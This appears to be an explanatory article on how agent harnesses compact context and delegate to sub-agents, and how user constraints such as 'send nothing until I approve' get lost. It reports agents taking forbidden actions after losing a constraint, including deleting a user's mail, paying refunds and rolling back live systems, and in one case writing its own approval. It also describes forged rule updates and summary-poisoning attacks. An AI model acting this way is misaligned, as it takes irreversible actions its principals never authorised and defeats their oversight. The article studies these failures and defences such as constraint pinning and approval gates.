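# How a manager language model divides its context among sub-agents, and how authority is lost along the chain of delegation

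## Background: agents, context windows and delegated work

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model works on a task over many steps and can use tools such as a web search, a file editor or a payment system. When a task is large, an agent can divide it and start other agents to work on the parts, which is now common practice. According to Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*, a single lead agent can coordinate hundreds of others, and in some of the company's tests more than a thousand. Every agent in such a team works from a limited amount of text, and most work from text that another agent wrote. The agents therefore restate the user's wishes repeatedly, and a limit the user set at the start can constrain an agent only if it is still in that agent's text when it acts.

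Suppose a finance officer asks an agent to check 40 supplier invoices against the purchase orders and prepare the payments, but to send nothing until the officer approves. The agent can search the company's mail and accounts. It also has a tool that can send payments, which it will need after the officer approves them.

### Tokens, tool calls and the harness

A language model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are short strings of characters. A common word may be one token, while a long word may be several. Google says a token in its Gemini models is about four characters, and 100 tokens are about 60 to 80 English words. The officer's request is about 40 tokens long. An invoice with its purchase order, delivery note and related mail could easily take up 10,000 tokens.

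The context window is the amount of text, counted in tokens, that the model can take into account when it produces its next output. Beyond that text, the model has only what it learned in training, which includes a great deal about invoices in general and nothing about these forty. Nothing carries over automatically from one call to the next. If the officer's condition was in the input for the first call but is missing from the input for the fiftieth, the model will handle the fiftieth as if the officer had never set it.

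Ordinary software, called the harness, decides what goes into the context window. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes the harness of OpenDev, an open-source programming agent, as the layer around the model's loop that runs the tools, manages the context, enforces safety rules and saves the session's state.

In the invoice case, the harness would first put together an input containing the developer's standing instructions, a description of each tool, the officer's request and the history of everything that has happened so far. The model's output may then contain a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and the values to use with it, such as the tool for opening documents and invoice number 17. The model cannot open the document itself, so the harness parses the call, opens the document, adds its text to the history and sends the whole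 history back to the model. This loop continues until an output contains no tool call, and the harness passes that output to the officer as the answer.

Money therefore moves only when the harness carries out a payment call, and a harness can hold that call back. Depending on its settings, OpenDev's harness can wait for a person's approval before running a command, and it blocks commands that match a list of dangerous patterns. If "Send nothing until I approve" appears only in the context window, the harness doesn't enforce it, and the instruction can work only by influencing the model's next output.

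### Why a large window is still scarce

The leading models of late 2026 have context windows of about a million tokens. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists 1 million for Claude Fable 5.2 and the three other models in its current line-up. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000. TrustList's directory entry *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026) lists the same number for the successor OpenAI released in November, with at most 922,000 tokens available for input. AI Toolbox (2026) lists 1,048,576 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Anthropic equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so a million tokens is about 2,500 pages. Forty invoice files of 10,000 tokens each would fit, since they total 400,000 tokens.

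They fit less comfortably than that suggests, because every search result, failed attempt and intermediate note also stays in the history unless the harness removes it. Bui reports that long sessions routinely exceed the model's token budget. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) gives an average of 8 million tokens and 154 turns per problem for one coding model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, on a set of software-engineering tasks. That is about 52,000 tokens per turn, so the total presumably counts the same history again each time the harness sent it, rather than measuring a history eight times the size of the window. The total is better evidence of how much text the model processes than of overflow.

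Re-sending the history with every call adds up quickly. If each step adds 5,000 tokens and the agent takes 100 steps, the history ends at 500,000 tokens, half a window. The input across all the calls totals 5,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or 25.25 million tokens, which costs $202 at Fable 5.2's price of $8 per million input tokens. Providers reduce this cost with caching, which reuses the computation for text that has not changed since the previous call. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens for such text, so the input for the same job costs roughly $9, excluding any storage fee.

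Long prompts can also cost more per token. OpenAI doubles the input price of the whole request when a GPT-6 Astra prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens. The forty invoice files would exceed that threshold. Claude Haiku 5.5 becomes five times more expensive above 100,000 tokens, according to the price table in Franzen's *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available* (2026). Some of the increase reflects the hardware. *You don't need long context* (2026) reports that, for several open models measured on a small NVIDIA machine, each new output token takes longer and needs more memory as the context grows. For the strongest open models, the gap in cost may reach a factor of seven.

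Falling accuracy is the more serious worry, and the evidence on it is messier. *General Decision Models* (2026) reports results for Jev, a model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing freely, on LongBench, a collection of tasks on long texts. Jev got 93.5% right on texts of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and 74.5% at around 20,000, which is a fiftieth of a modern context window. The long texts came with different questions from the short ones, so some of the drop may come from difficulty rather than length. In another test, where the answer depended on one sentence in the text, Jev's accuracy was lowest, at 80.4%, when that sentence was near the middle. The generative models in the comparison were also least accurate there.

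Researchers call the decline context rot and have usually attributed it to length. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) describes an experiment that tried to separate length from what normally comes with it. The experimenters gave five models lists of keys and values, asked for the value of one key, and filled the rest of the context with either neutral text or statements in the same format as the evidence, for a total of 512 to 32,000 tokens. Neutral text had little effect. Four of the five models stayed between 97% and 100% correct up to 4,000 tokens, and one of them did so up to 32,000. But a single statement that gave the requested key a different value multiplied the loss (a penalty that grows as the model assigns less probability to the right answer) by 9 to 110. The share of the model's attention (its internal weighting of different parts of the input) that fell on the evidence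 explained 35 to 58% of the variation in loss, while length, on a logarithmic scale, explained 2 to 8%.

A test at a much larger scale supports the same conclusion. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) padded abstract puzzles with other, randomly chosen puzzles until the input grew from about 99,000 tokens to 790,000. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 44.2% to 42.0%, a difference that could be due to chance.

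On this account, forty invoices are close to the worst thing to put in a context window, because they share a format and repeat the same fields, and a supplier that has changed banks will appear with two account numbers. Instructions may face the same competition. An e-mail in the files reading "approved, please pay today" could plausibly compete with the officer's condition as a rival value competes with the true one, though none of these experiments tested this.

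The losses can be larger for agents than for models answering a single question, and their cause is less clear. The review *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) cites a 2025 result in which web agents succeeded at 40 to 50% of short tasks, but could fall below 10% when the same tasks were part of a longer history, even with the relevant information still in the window. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) reports that four flagship models often gave up on long searches, or gave an unsure and wrong answer, well before the window was full, even on easy questions.

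*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) suggests another cause of failure, the number of steps that depend on one another. Each doubling of the task's horizon cut the odds of success by about 36%. Padding the context made agents perform worse overall but did not steepen the decline, with the odds falling by about 33% per doubling. Compressing the context did steepen it, and the odds roughly halved with each doubling. A large window therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will use what is in it, and discarding text can also do harm. Bui describes "instruction fade-out", in which standing instructions lose their influence during long sessions. OpenDev's harness counters this by inserting short reminders at the point of decision.

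### Managers, sub-agents and the delegation chain

An agent with a crowded context window can give parts of its work to other agents, each with its own window. The principal is the person or organisation they all act for, here the finance officer. The manager (engineers also say orchestrator or lead agent) is the agent that divides the task, and a sub-agent is an agent the manager starts for part of it. The manager gives each sub-agent a brief, which is the text the sub-agent starts from, and gets back a report at the end.

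```
officer  -- request -->  manager  -- brief -->   sub-agent  -- tool call -->  mail, accounts
officer  <-- answer ---  manager  <-- report --  sub-agent  <-- result -----  mail, accounts
```

A handoff is any point where one agent's text becomes the basis for another agent's work. The delegation chain is the sequence of handoffs from the principal to the agent that acts, and each step in it is a hop. The chain gets longer when a harness lets sub-agents start their own sub-agents.

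In OpenDev, starting a sub-agent is a tool call. The harness runs the new agent with an empty history, so it doesn't inherit the manager's conversation. The harness also shows the sub-agent only the tools listed for its type, while the main agent has the full set.

Garg (2026), in *The Orchestrator's Tax*, argues that the real value of sub-agents lies in what they keep out of the manager's context window, rather than in the speed of running several at once, which is the usual justification. Garg, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, came to this view during a programming session with four sub-agents. The manager suggested checking on them, Garg agreed, and the tool fetched a sub-agent's complete raw transcript, tens of thousands of tokens long, into the manager's window. A second check did the same. Every later call then included this text, whether or not it was still useful. Garg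 had no exact token counts and relied on the manager's own assessment that this added the most token overhead in the session, so the episode illustrates the mechanism but does not measure the size of its effect.

The manager might give ten of the invoices to each of four sub-agents. Each sub-agent reads about 100,000 tokens of documents and returns a one-page summary, for example that eight invoices match their orders, one is a duplicate, and one is for goods that never arrived. The manager's window then holds four pages instead of 400,000 tokens. But the sub-agents don't see the officer's request unless the manager includes it in their briefs, and a brief about matching invoices to orders can look complete without it.

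A sub-agent receives its tools separately from its brief, so one that has the payment tool can send money whether or not its brief mentions the officer's condition. Its technical ability then exceeds its authority, meaning what the officer has permitted, though nobody intended this. Keeping the payment tool with the manager prevents that mismatch in the sub-agent, but a summary may later replace the early part of the manager's history, which contained the condition, and leave the condition out.

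The case raises the questions of how a manager and its harness fit work of this size into limited context windows, and whether the officer's instruction to "send nothing until I approve" reaches the agent that holds the payment tool.

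## Compaction: replacing an agent's history with a summary

An agent that has filled its context window cannot continue until the harness makes room, usually by compaction. A model writes a summary of the work so far, the harness replaces most of the history with it, and the agent continues from the summary.

### How a compaction runs

The harness counts the tokens in the history as the agent works and starts a compaction when the count reaches a threshold. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the condition as ℓ(H) ≥ αL, where ℓ(H) is the length of the history in tokens, L is the size of the context window and α is a fraction the developer chooses. In Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing models, α is 0.9 by default (UK AISI, *Compaction*). *Building an internal agent*, an engineer's notes on a company's own system, gives 80%. Amazon's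 cloud service instead uses a fixed count, which is 150,000 tokens by default (AWS, *Compaction*). Anthropic's *Compaction overview* also describes compaction on demand, in which the developer's application controls when a summary is requested, and recommends this instead of a threshold.

At the threshold, the harness sends the model the history followed by a prompt to summarise it. The Anthropic prompt that Wang and colleagues tested calls for anything that would help the agent continue, such as the state of the work and the next steps, but doesn't mention limits the user has set. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, uses the Pi prompt, which divides the summary into seven sections, including one headed "Constraints & Preferences". Developers can usually write their own prompt.

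Harnesses differ in what they keep word for word. The system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, normally survives. OpenClaw's *Compaction* describes a harness that also keeps the most recent messages intact and summarises only the older ones. Inspect keeps the input messages, including the request that started the task. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) uses a set-up in which the summary replaces the whole history, including the user's first message. The finance officer's condition would survive in Inspect whatever the summary contained, but in this last set-up it would survive only if the model restated it.

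To resume, the harness builds a new input from the system prompt, the summary, any messages it has kept and usually an instruction to continue. The full history may still exist in a log, but the model no longer receives it. The officer may also be unable to check the summary. For example, OpenAI returns the compacted history as an encrypted item that it describes as "not intended to be human-interpretable".

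Suppose the invoice agent has a window of 200,000 tokens, and compaction starts when the window is 80% full (160,000 tokens) and produces a summary of 4,000 tokens. The system prompt and tool descriptions take up 10,000 tokens, which compaction always keeps. As before, the officer's request takes up 40 tokens and each invoice file 10,000.

```

tokens in the window
system prompt, tools, request                   10,040
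after invoice 15                               160,040    first compaction
system prompt, tools, summary                   14,000
after invoice 30                               164,000    second compaction
system prompt, tools, new summary               14,000
after invoice 40                               114,000
```

The agent reaches the payments after two compactions. The first reduced a history of 150,040 tokens, including the officer's 40-token request, to 4,000. If a summary gave every part of the history space in proportion to its length, the request would get about one token. A good summary isn't proportional, but the condition survives only because the model picks it out. The model then writes the second summary from the first one and 15 more invoices, without the officer's original message.

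Real summaries can be much more compressed than this. In Wang and colleagues' tests, compaction shortened histories of 100,000 tokens by a factor of 182 on average. Summary length also barely depended on history length. One model wrote 672 tokens about a history of 10,000 tokens and 857 about a history of 100,000, so the summary of the longer history had much less room for each detail.

### Truncation, masking and notes in files

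Summarising is one of several ways to make room, and the alternatives treat the officer's condition quite differently.

Truncation deletes messages without replacing them, usually starting with the oldest. It requires no model call, but it is the method most likely to lose a condition stated at the start of the session, unless the harness exempts the first message, as Inspect's version does.

Masking removes old tool outputs and leaves the conversation around them. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a version that replaces each cleared result with a placeholder, so the model can tell something was there. Inspect's version keeps the last three results by default. Masking is attractive for the invoice job because almost all the bulk is in the documents the agent opened, and masking would keep the officer's message, which isn't a tool output. Salle and colleagues cite an earlier comparison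 on programming tasks in which masking solved as many problems as summarising did, at lower cost. But an agent's own messages and tool calls also accumulate, so masking alone will not be enough for a long enough session.

An agent can also write notes to files before compaction removes its history. Inspect warns the model when compaction is near so that it can save what matters. The system in *Building an internal agent* stores the entire old context as a file that the agent can search. The officer's condition would still be in that file, but if the summary omits it, the agent has no reason to search for it.

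### What compaction costs in task performance

Compaction often does little harm to an agent's finished work. Salle and colleagues ran four models in one harness, OpenCode, on three sets of long tasks. In PaperBench, the agent writes the code to reproduce a machine-learning paper. In ProgramBench, it rebuilds a program from the documentation and a copy it can run but not read. In PostTrainBench, it trains a small language model. They varied the compaction threshold between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 compacted about 15 times per run at the lowest threshold and about twice at the highest, yet its scores hardly changed. Claude Opus 4.6's scores hardly changed either. But GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller window, scored 0.38 on PaperBench at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 from 260,000 tokens upwards. Gemini 3.1 Pro compacted too rarely to show whether compaction affected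 its scores.

The experimenters also compared ordinary summarising with four variations, and none was reliably better. Saving the full history to a file didn't help the two models with large context windows, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24 with it. Some variations hurt one model but not another. When the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the summaries, GPT-5.4's score on PaperBench dropped from 0.59 to 0.43 while Opus 4.6's stayed the same, so a developer who tests a smaller summariser with one model learns little about its effect on another.

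The samples are small (three papers, two programs, and two runs per task and setting), and the PostTrainBench results were too noisy to interpret, so the experiments could have missed a modest harm from compaction. The finding also fits poorly with *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, in which compressing the context made success fall faster as tasks grew longer.

A likely reason for the good scores is the kind of task. Each task has one goal, fixed at the start, and no user who adds to it. The agent's progress is in files, so after a compaction it can open its own code and see what it has built, even if the summary left it out. Salle and colleagues contrast this with a test called OOLONG-Pairs, whose answers depend on almost every line of the input. An agent that relied on compaction scored 0.1 on that test, against 70.5 on a web-search test. Checking forty invoices for duplicates is partly a task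 of that kind, since invoice 33 may repeat invoice 3. The agent can notice the repeat only if the summary kept invoice 3's number and amount or the agent opens the old file again.

Limits on how to do the work are usually not saved on disk, and a benchmark score may not reflect their loss. The loss can be measured in ProgramBench, where the first message gives the agent three rules: don't copy the original program into the submission, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. An agent that forgets all three can still score well, perhaps better than if it had remembered them.

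Salle and colleagues had a model check every summary for the three rules. On average, the first summary in a run omitted 0.92 of them, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the summarising prompt included an explicit request for constraints that should persist. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76, and Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 and never left out all three. GPT-5.3-Codex also compacted most often at the lowest threshold, so part of the rise may reflect which runs reached the later summaries. Once a rule is missing from one summary, the model writing the next one has no source from which to restore it.

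Agents that broke the rules began before the first compaction, so the runs don't support the conclusion that they cheated because they had lost the rules. The cheating may even have led to the loss, if a model that is already copying the original has less reason to restate the rule against it.

### Which instructions summaries leave out

Benchmark rules are artificial, so Salle and colleagues turned to SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions between programmers and coding agents. From 44 sessions with at least one compaction, they extracted 269 constraints that users had set before the compaction and that still applied. The next summary lost 19% of them when judged by one model, and 24.5% when judged by a second model from another developer.

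The loss rate varied widely by type of instruction. Summaries lost 6.2% of the specifications of what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work, such as pausing for review between phases, and 36.8% of the limits on what to touch. "Match each invoice to its purchase order" resembles a specification, while "send nothing until I approve" resembles the other two types. The experimenters' explanation is that a model writing a summary selects what it needs to continue, and an agent can continue without a prohibition.

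Wang and colleagues built a larger and harsher test suite, CONPACT. It inserts one side constraint into a long history, compacts the history and checks whether the constraint is still there. They define a side constraint as a user's requirement about how to do a task that stays in force for later turns and could be removed without changing the task itself. The 15 constraints range from "Don't write my phone number into any file, note, or form" to answering only in bullet points. In the standard condition, the constraint is in the first user message, about 100,000 tokens before the summarising prompt. GPT-5.4 labels whether the constraint survived, and its labels matched a human annotator's on all 50 cases that both labelled.

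The table gives the percentage of constraints that survived, for histories from tool-using agents, web research and ordinary chat. The name in brackets identifies the summarising prompt.

| Method | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the last five turns | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LLMLingua-2 (deletes individual tokens) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-4-E4B (Anthropic) | 12.5 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
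| Qwen3-30B (Anthropic) | 2.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b (Anthropic) | 18.5 | 8.4 | 1.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b (Pi) | 36.3 | 19.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (Anthropic), 220,000 tokens | 53.7 | 26.0 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (Pi), 220,000 tokens | 88.4 | 98.0 | 6.7 |

The paper's headline figure of 17% retention is the simple average of these numbers. Excluding the two methods that don't write summaries raises it to 23%. The spread is more informative than either average. For example, with the Pi prompt, which has a heading for constraints, GPT-5.4-mini kept nearly everything in research sessions and almost nothing in chat.

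Whether a constraint survived also depended on its position. When gpt-oss-120b summarised tool-use sessions with the Pi prompt, it kept 36% of constraints from the first user message, 57% from the middle and 80% from the last message before the compaction. So a condition that the officer sets at the outset is the most likely to be lost. Constraints survived more often when the history was shorter, or when they were marked as important or repeated. Most of the benefit of repetition came from the first ten repetitions, and it levelled off at about thirty.

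Summaries of real coding sessions in SWE-chat kept 81% of constraints, while those in CONPACT kept 17%. Some of the gap is surely due to CONPACT's design. Each of its chat histories joins well over a hundred separate conversations, and a model might reasonably treat an instruction from the first of them as out of date, whereas SWE-chat's constraints concern the work in progress. But the design can't explain the whole gap, because Wang and colleagues also collected 126 constraints that people had written in real bug reports and feature requests, left them where they were in the agents' sessions, and found that no method kept more than 28.6%. Small open models wrote most of those summaries, while the SWE-chat sessions came from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The quality of the summariser probably explains much of the difference, which would fit the large differences between models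 on ProgramBench. Neither study covers the flagship models of late 2026, which may well do better.

### From a missing constraint to a forbidden action

A lost constraint does damage only when the agent does something the constraint would have prevented. The best-known case comes mainly from the posts of Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, which Willison (2026) reproduced on 23 February. After trying OpenClaw on a small test inbox, Yue asked it to suggest what to archive or delete in a real one, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and by Yue's account the agent "lost my original instruction" in the process and began deleting mail. Yue couldn't stop it from a phone and ran to the computer it was running on.

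A screenshot supports part of this. Willison says it shows the agent issuing commands to clear out old mail while Yue tells it to stop, several times over three minutes. (Why a stop order may not reach a running agent is a separate problem.) It is less clear how much mail was lost. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent "attempted to delete emails", and relies on one press report. The OECD's machine-written entry, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), gives hundreds of messages. Fortune (2026) reported that a speaker at the Mobile World Congress in March told the audience the agent had deleted the "entire inbox".

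Yue diagnosed the cause. The diagnosis is plausible, but the screenshot shows the agent's commands and not the summary it was working from. Yue was also not entirely sure. When someone suggested that other instructions had told the agent to be proactive, Yue replied that those instructions had been deleted beforehand, but added "Maybe I missed something", in a post quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

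Wang and colleagues tested whether compaction could produce such a result. They gave gpt-oss-120b an inbox of 460 messages (about 157,000 tokens) and asked it to suggest deletions, but told it "don't act until I tell you to". The deletion tool had no approval step. At 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted the history using OpenClaw's summarising prompt. A scripted user then wrote "Keep going" or something equivalent, but never approved a deletion. The researchers made 20 summaries this way and continued from each with five different phrases, for a total of 100 sessions.

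No agent deleted anything before the compaction, but agents in 30 of the 100 sessions did afterwards. The summary had lost the constraint in 75 sessions, and 28 of these (37%) ended in a deletion, compared with two (8%) of the 25 sessions where the summary kept it. These percentages are rough because the 100 sessions share only 20 summaries, five of which kept the constraint. They do show that losing the constraint doesn't always cause a violation, and that a violation can happen even when the constraint is kept. In one session, the summary had turned the request for suggestions into a task of deleting promotional mail and spam, which is worse than an omission because "keep going" then reads as an instruction to delete.

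In that experiment, the model decided what to leave out. In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) deliberately left constraints out of the summaries. This doesn't show how often summaries lose constraints, but it isolates the effect of losing them. Five models worked through simulated office and technical tasks in which a forbidden action became available late in the run and a permitted way to finish always remained open.

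In the first six task areas, agents violated the constraint in 55% of runs when it was missing and the forbidden action was available. They did so in 9% of runs when the constraint was in view, and in none when the forbidden action was unavailable. Time pressure made comparatively little difference. Across ten further areas, all under pressure, agents committed violations in 62% of runs without the constraint. In the two areas closest to the invoice case, agents placed binding orders with suppliers in 80% of runs and paid out customer refunds in 48%. When the experimenters restored only the constraint, there were no violations in 250 runs.

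They then tested whether shortening the history itself caused the violations. In four task areas, agents working from a summary that kept the constraints committed no violations, the same as agents with the full history. With summaries that omitted the constraints, the violation rate was 87%. These four areas had the highest rates in the earlier test, so 87% is not typical. In one pair of runs, the operator had asked the agent to prepare to undo a failed software update but to wait for the release owner before touching the live system. One summary kept the instruction to wait, and the agent asked the owner. The other recorded only that the goal was to recover the system, that a staged check had failed and that a direct rollback was available. With that summary, the same model carried out the rollback on its next turn.

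The pattern was similar when a model wrote the summaries. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave seven models a rule early in a session, compacted the history and then made a request that would break the rule. No model complied with the request when it had the full history. After one compaction, 30% of runs ended in a violation, ranging from none for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. In a check on part of these data and on runs with hostile text added, the violation rate was zero when the summary kept the rule and 38% when it lost it. Chen set tight limits on the length of the summaries, and the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23% as the limit fell from 300 words to 15.

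The increase in violations depended heavily on the kind of rule. Rules that a model's training already supports, such as not revealing a customer's social security number, hardly depended on the summary, and violations rose by only 6 percentage points. For a company's own rules, such as a spending limit or a ban on e-mailing outsiders, violations rose by 50 points. A model has no general reason to think that paying a valid invoice is wrong. The officer's condition is entirely of this second kind, so once it is gone, nothing in the model's training replaces it.

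Chen also had one model write the summary and another act on it. Agents working from GLM-5.1's summaries broke the rule in 7 to 13% of runs, whichever of three models was acting. Agents working from DeepSeek's summaries broke it in 33 to 93% of runs, and GLM-5.1 itself broke it in 53% when acting on them. A model that appears to follow rules reliably may do so only because its own summaries are good. Developers who save money by having a cheaper model write the summaries are changing the part of the system that most affects compliance.

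### Keeping constraints out of the summary

If summarising loses constraints, the harness can store them separately and add them, word for word, to the new context after every compaction. Chen calls this constraint pinning.

Asking for a better summary is simpler, but it only partly solves the problem. Wang and colleagues added an instruction to the Anthropic prompt to preserve every constraint the user had set. On the chat histories, retention rose from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3-30B.

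Their alternative uses a second, small model, Qwen3.5-9B, which reads each user message as it arrives and copies any lasting constraint into a list. The harness appends the list to the summary. This method preserved 90–95% of constraints in the three settings. Accuracy on test questions about the constraints rose from about 54%, little better than guessing between two options, to 93–96%. The extra work took from a fraction of a second to 13 seconds per 100,000 tokens, depending on the number of user messages.

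In Chen's experiments, pinning reduced violations to zero in all seven models and added about 47 tokens. It did not make the agents too cautious to be useful. They completed 99% of permitted actions with the rule pinned, compared with 90% when the rule was only in the full history. A system prompt that survives compaction protected rules equally well, but this only works for rules known in advance. The finance officer types a condition into the conversation and probably has no access to the system prompt.

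The list has to contain the right constraints, and recognising them also takes judgement. Wang and colleagues' extractor did worst on limits on actions, the most dangerous type to lose, catching 83% of them in chat. Its prompt limits it to instructions that would still apply if the user turned to something unrelated, and excludes those that belong to the current task. The extractor could therefore skip "Send nothing until I approve", since the officer said it about these forty invoices. A looser prompt would catch it, but the list would be longer and contain more stale entries. The extractor also reads only what the user writes, so it would miss a limit in a contract or policy document that the agent opened.

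An agent may disobey a constraint even when the constraint is in its context. In the inbox experiment, Wang and colleagues repeated all 100 sessions with the original constraint added to the first message after the compaction. Sessions with unapproved deletions fell from 30 to 13. In one of the 13, the agent wrote a statement resembling an approval and then acted on it. In another, it asked for confirmation but called the deletion tool in the same turn, and eventually deleted eight messages.

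The 13% rate in the inbox experiment is well above the zero that Ying and colleagues and Chen report. Differences between the experiments may explain the gap. Chen's agents faced a single request and made a single tool call, while the inbox agents kept working with the deletion tool available, sometimes for many turns, as the reminder fell further back in their context. The inbox agents also still had the faulty summary. Where it described the task as deleting mail, the agent had two conflicting accounts of what the user wanted, and the reminder corrected only one sentence. The inbox experiment also used only one model, which may be worse than others at following instructions. Because the zeros come from short, clean tests, the 13% is probably the better guide to a long session with a mid-sized model.

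An attacker can also forge an update to pinned rules. Chen placed a message in the recent conversation that claimed to come from the operator and to replace the pinned rules, and violations rose from zero to 17%. Labelling the rules as impossible to override from the conversation reduced this to 10%. The model receives the real rule and the false update as text in the same window and can't reliably tell who wrote which. An attacker can also target the summary. Without pinning, a document containing instructions to omit old policy notes, worded to suit each summariser model, led to violations in 65 to 100% of runs.

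Pinning still adds so little overhead that there is little reason to go without it. But it puts a reminder in just one agent's context, and a sub-agent benefits only if the harness or the manager passes the list on. Pinning also doesn't restrict the tools. OpenClaw and the agents in the inbox experiment could delete mail throughout because nothing outside the model checked their tool calls before they reached the mailbox. A harness that holds payment calls for approval, as OpenDev's can hold commands, would do so even if the summary had dropped the condition.

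## Forking: giving parts of a task to sub-agents with their own context

Forking keeps most of the text out of an agent's window by having another agent read it, whereas compaction shortens text the agent has already read.

A manager forks when it calls a tool that makes the harness start a sub-agent with its own context window. The sub-agent starts with the manager's brief, plus either a copy of the manager's context or a fresh set of standing instructions. When it finishes, the manager continues with its original context, the brief and the sub-agent's report. Everything else the sub-agent read or wrote stays outside the manager's context window. Anthropic uses "fork" only for sub-agents that start with a copy of the manager's context, while researchers also use it for delegation in general.

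### Copying, waiting and nesting

According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), an ordinary sub-agent in Claude Code receives its own system prompt, the manager's message, the project's instruction files and a snapshot of the state of the code, but not the conversation. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* adds that two built-in types, which search code and gather material for plans, also start without the instruction files, to keep them fast and cheap. A forked sub-agent inherits the entire conversation, along with the manager's system prompt, tools and model. OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, can also fork. *Capture the lifecycle* (2026) reproduces code in which Codex takes a snapshot of the parent's history and starts the child from it.

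A copy carries the officer's condition word for word, unless compaction has already removed it, whereas a fresh sub-agent depends on the brief for it. A copy in Claude Code also has the manager's tools, so it would receive the payment tool and the condition together. But a copied history of 150,000 tokens leaves 50,000 in a 200,000-token window, enough for five invoice files.

The manager can wait for its sub-agents or carry on working. Codex waits for all the requested results and then returns one combined response, according to OpenAI's *Subagents*, so the wait lasts until the slowest sub-agent finishes. *Self-Manager* (Xu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that doesn't wait. At every turn it receives a list of its sub-agents with each one's task, state, running time and result, and it can start more or stop those it no longer needs. On a set of research tasks, this reduced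 the estimated running time from 193 seconds to 130 and raised the estimated cost from $0.07 to $0.09, based on token and tool counts. But a manager that doesn't wait also makes decisions while reports are still missing, and might tell the officer that the invoices are in order before the report on a duplicate arrives.

Some harnesses let sub-agents fork sub-agents of their own. If every agent starts k others, a tree of depth d contains 1 + k + k² + … + kᵈ agents. With k = 6, the total is 7 agents for a tree of depth one, 43 for depth two and 259 for depth three. By default, Codex allows one level and six open agent threads at a time. The cap on open threads doesn't limit the total number of agents, since finished agents make room for new ones. OpenAI advises against raising the depth without a specific need, because a broad instruction to delegate can then set off more delegation at every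 level.

### The basic algorithm

The same procedure can run the manager and every sub-agent. This version starts sub-agents fresh and waits for all of them.

```
run(brief, depth):
    context = standing instructions + tool descriptions + brief
    repeat:
        output = model(context)                        # plan the next step
        append output to context
        if output is a final report:
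            return output
        if output is an ordinary tool call:
            append the tool's result to context
        if output is a request to fork with briefs b1 ... bk:
            if depth = MAX_DEPTH or started + k > MAX_AGENTS:
                append "budget reached, do the work yourself"
            else:
                started = started + k
                reports = run(b1, depth+1), ..., run(bk, depth+1)
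                append reports to context              # collect and continue

started = 0
answer = run(the user's request, 0)
```

The harness could instead start the sub-agent with a copy of the manager's context plus the brief. To run sub-agents asynchronously, it would let the manager continue immediately and append each report when it arrived. The model decides when to fork and writes the briefs, but the harness enforces both budgets, so they hold even if the model ignores them. Only the first call to `run` receives the officer's request as an argument, and every later call receives text that a model wrote.

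### What forking does to the token count

Suppose the officer also wants a review of 20 supplier contracts of 30,000 tokens each. The contracts total 600,000 tokens, three times the size of a 200,000-token context window. If 20 sub-agents each read one contract and return a 1,500-token report, the manager receives 30,000 tokens in total.

Forking also changes the total amount of processing. Assume that every agent has 10,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions, and ignore the length of the briefs. A single agent with a million-token window opens one contract per step and makes 21 calls, with inputs growing from 10,000 tokens to 610,000. With forking, each sub-agent makes two calls, one of 10,000 tokens to request its contract and one of 40,000 to write its report. The manager also makes two calls of the same sizes. The prices use the Fable 5.2 rates given earlier, $8 per million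 new input tokens and $0.20 per million cached ones, and exclude output and any storage fee.

| | One agent | Manager and 20 sub-agents |
|---|---|---|
| Largest single input | 610,000 | 40,000 |
| Input tokens across all calls | 6.51 million | 1.05 million |
| Of these, new to the agent's cache | 610,000 | 840,000 |
| Input cost without caching | $52.08 | $8.40 |
| Input cost with caching | $6.06 | $6.76 |

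Without caching, forking cuts the bill by a factor of six, because a single agent re-sends every earlier contract at each step. For n documents of equal length, it processes n(n + 1)/2 document-lengths instead of n. Caching makes the re-sent text so cheap that forking costs slightly more here, since each of the 21 agents has to process its own instructions. A single agent could also avoid most of the re-sending by opening all 20 contracts in one step. With caching, the main reasons to fork these contracts are to fit the work into the context window and to improve accuracy.

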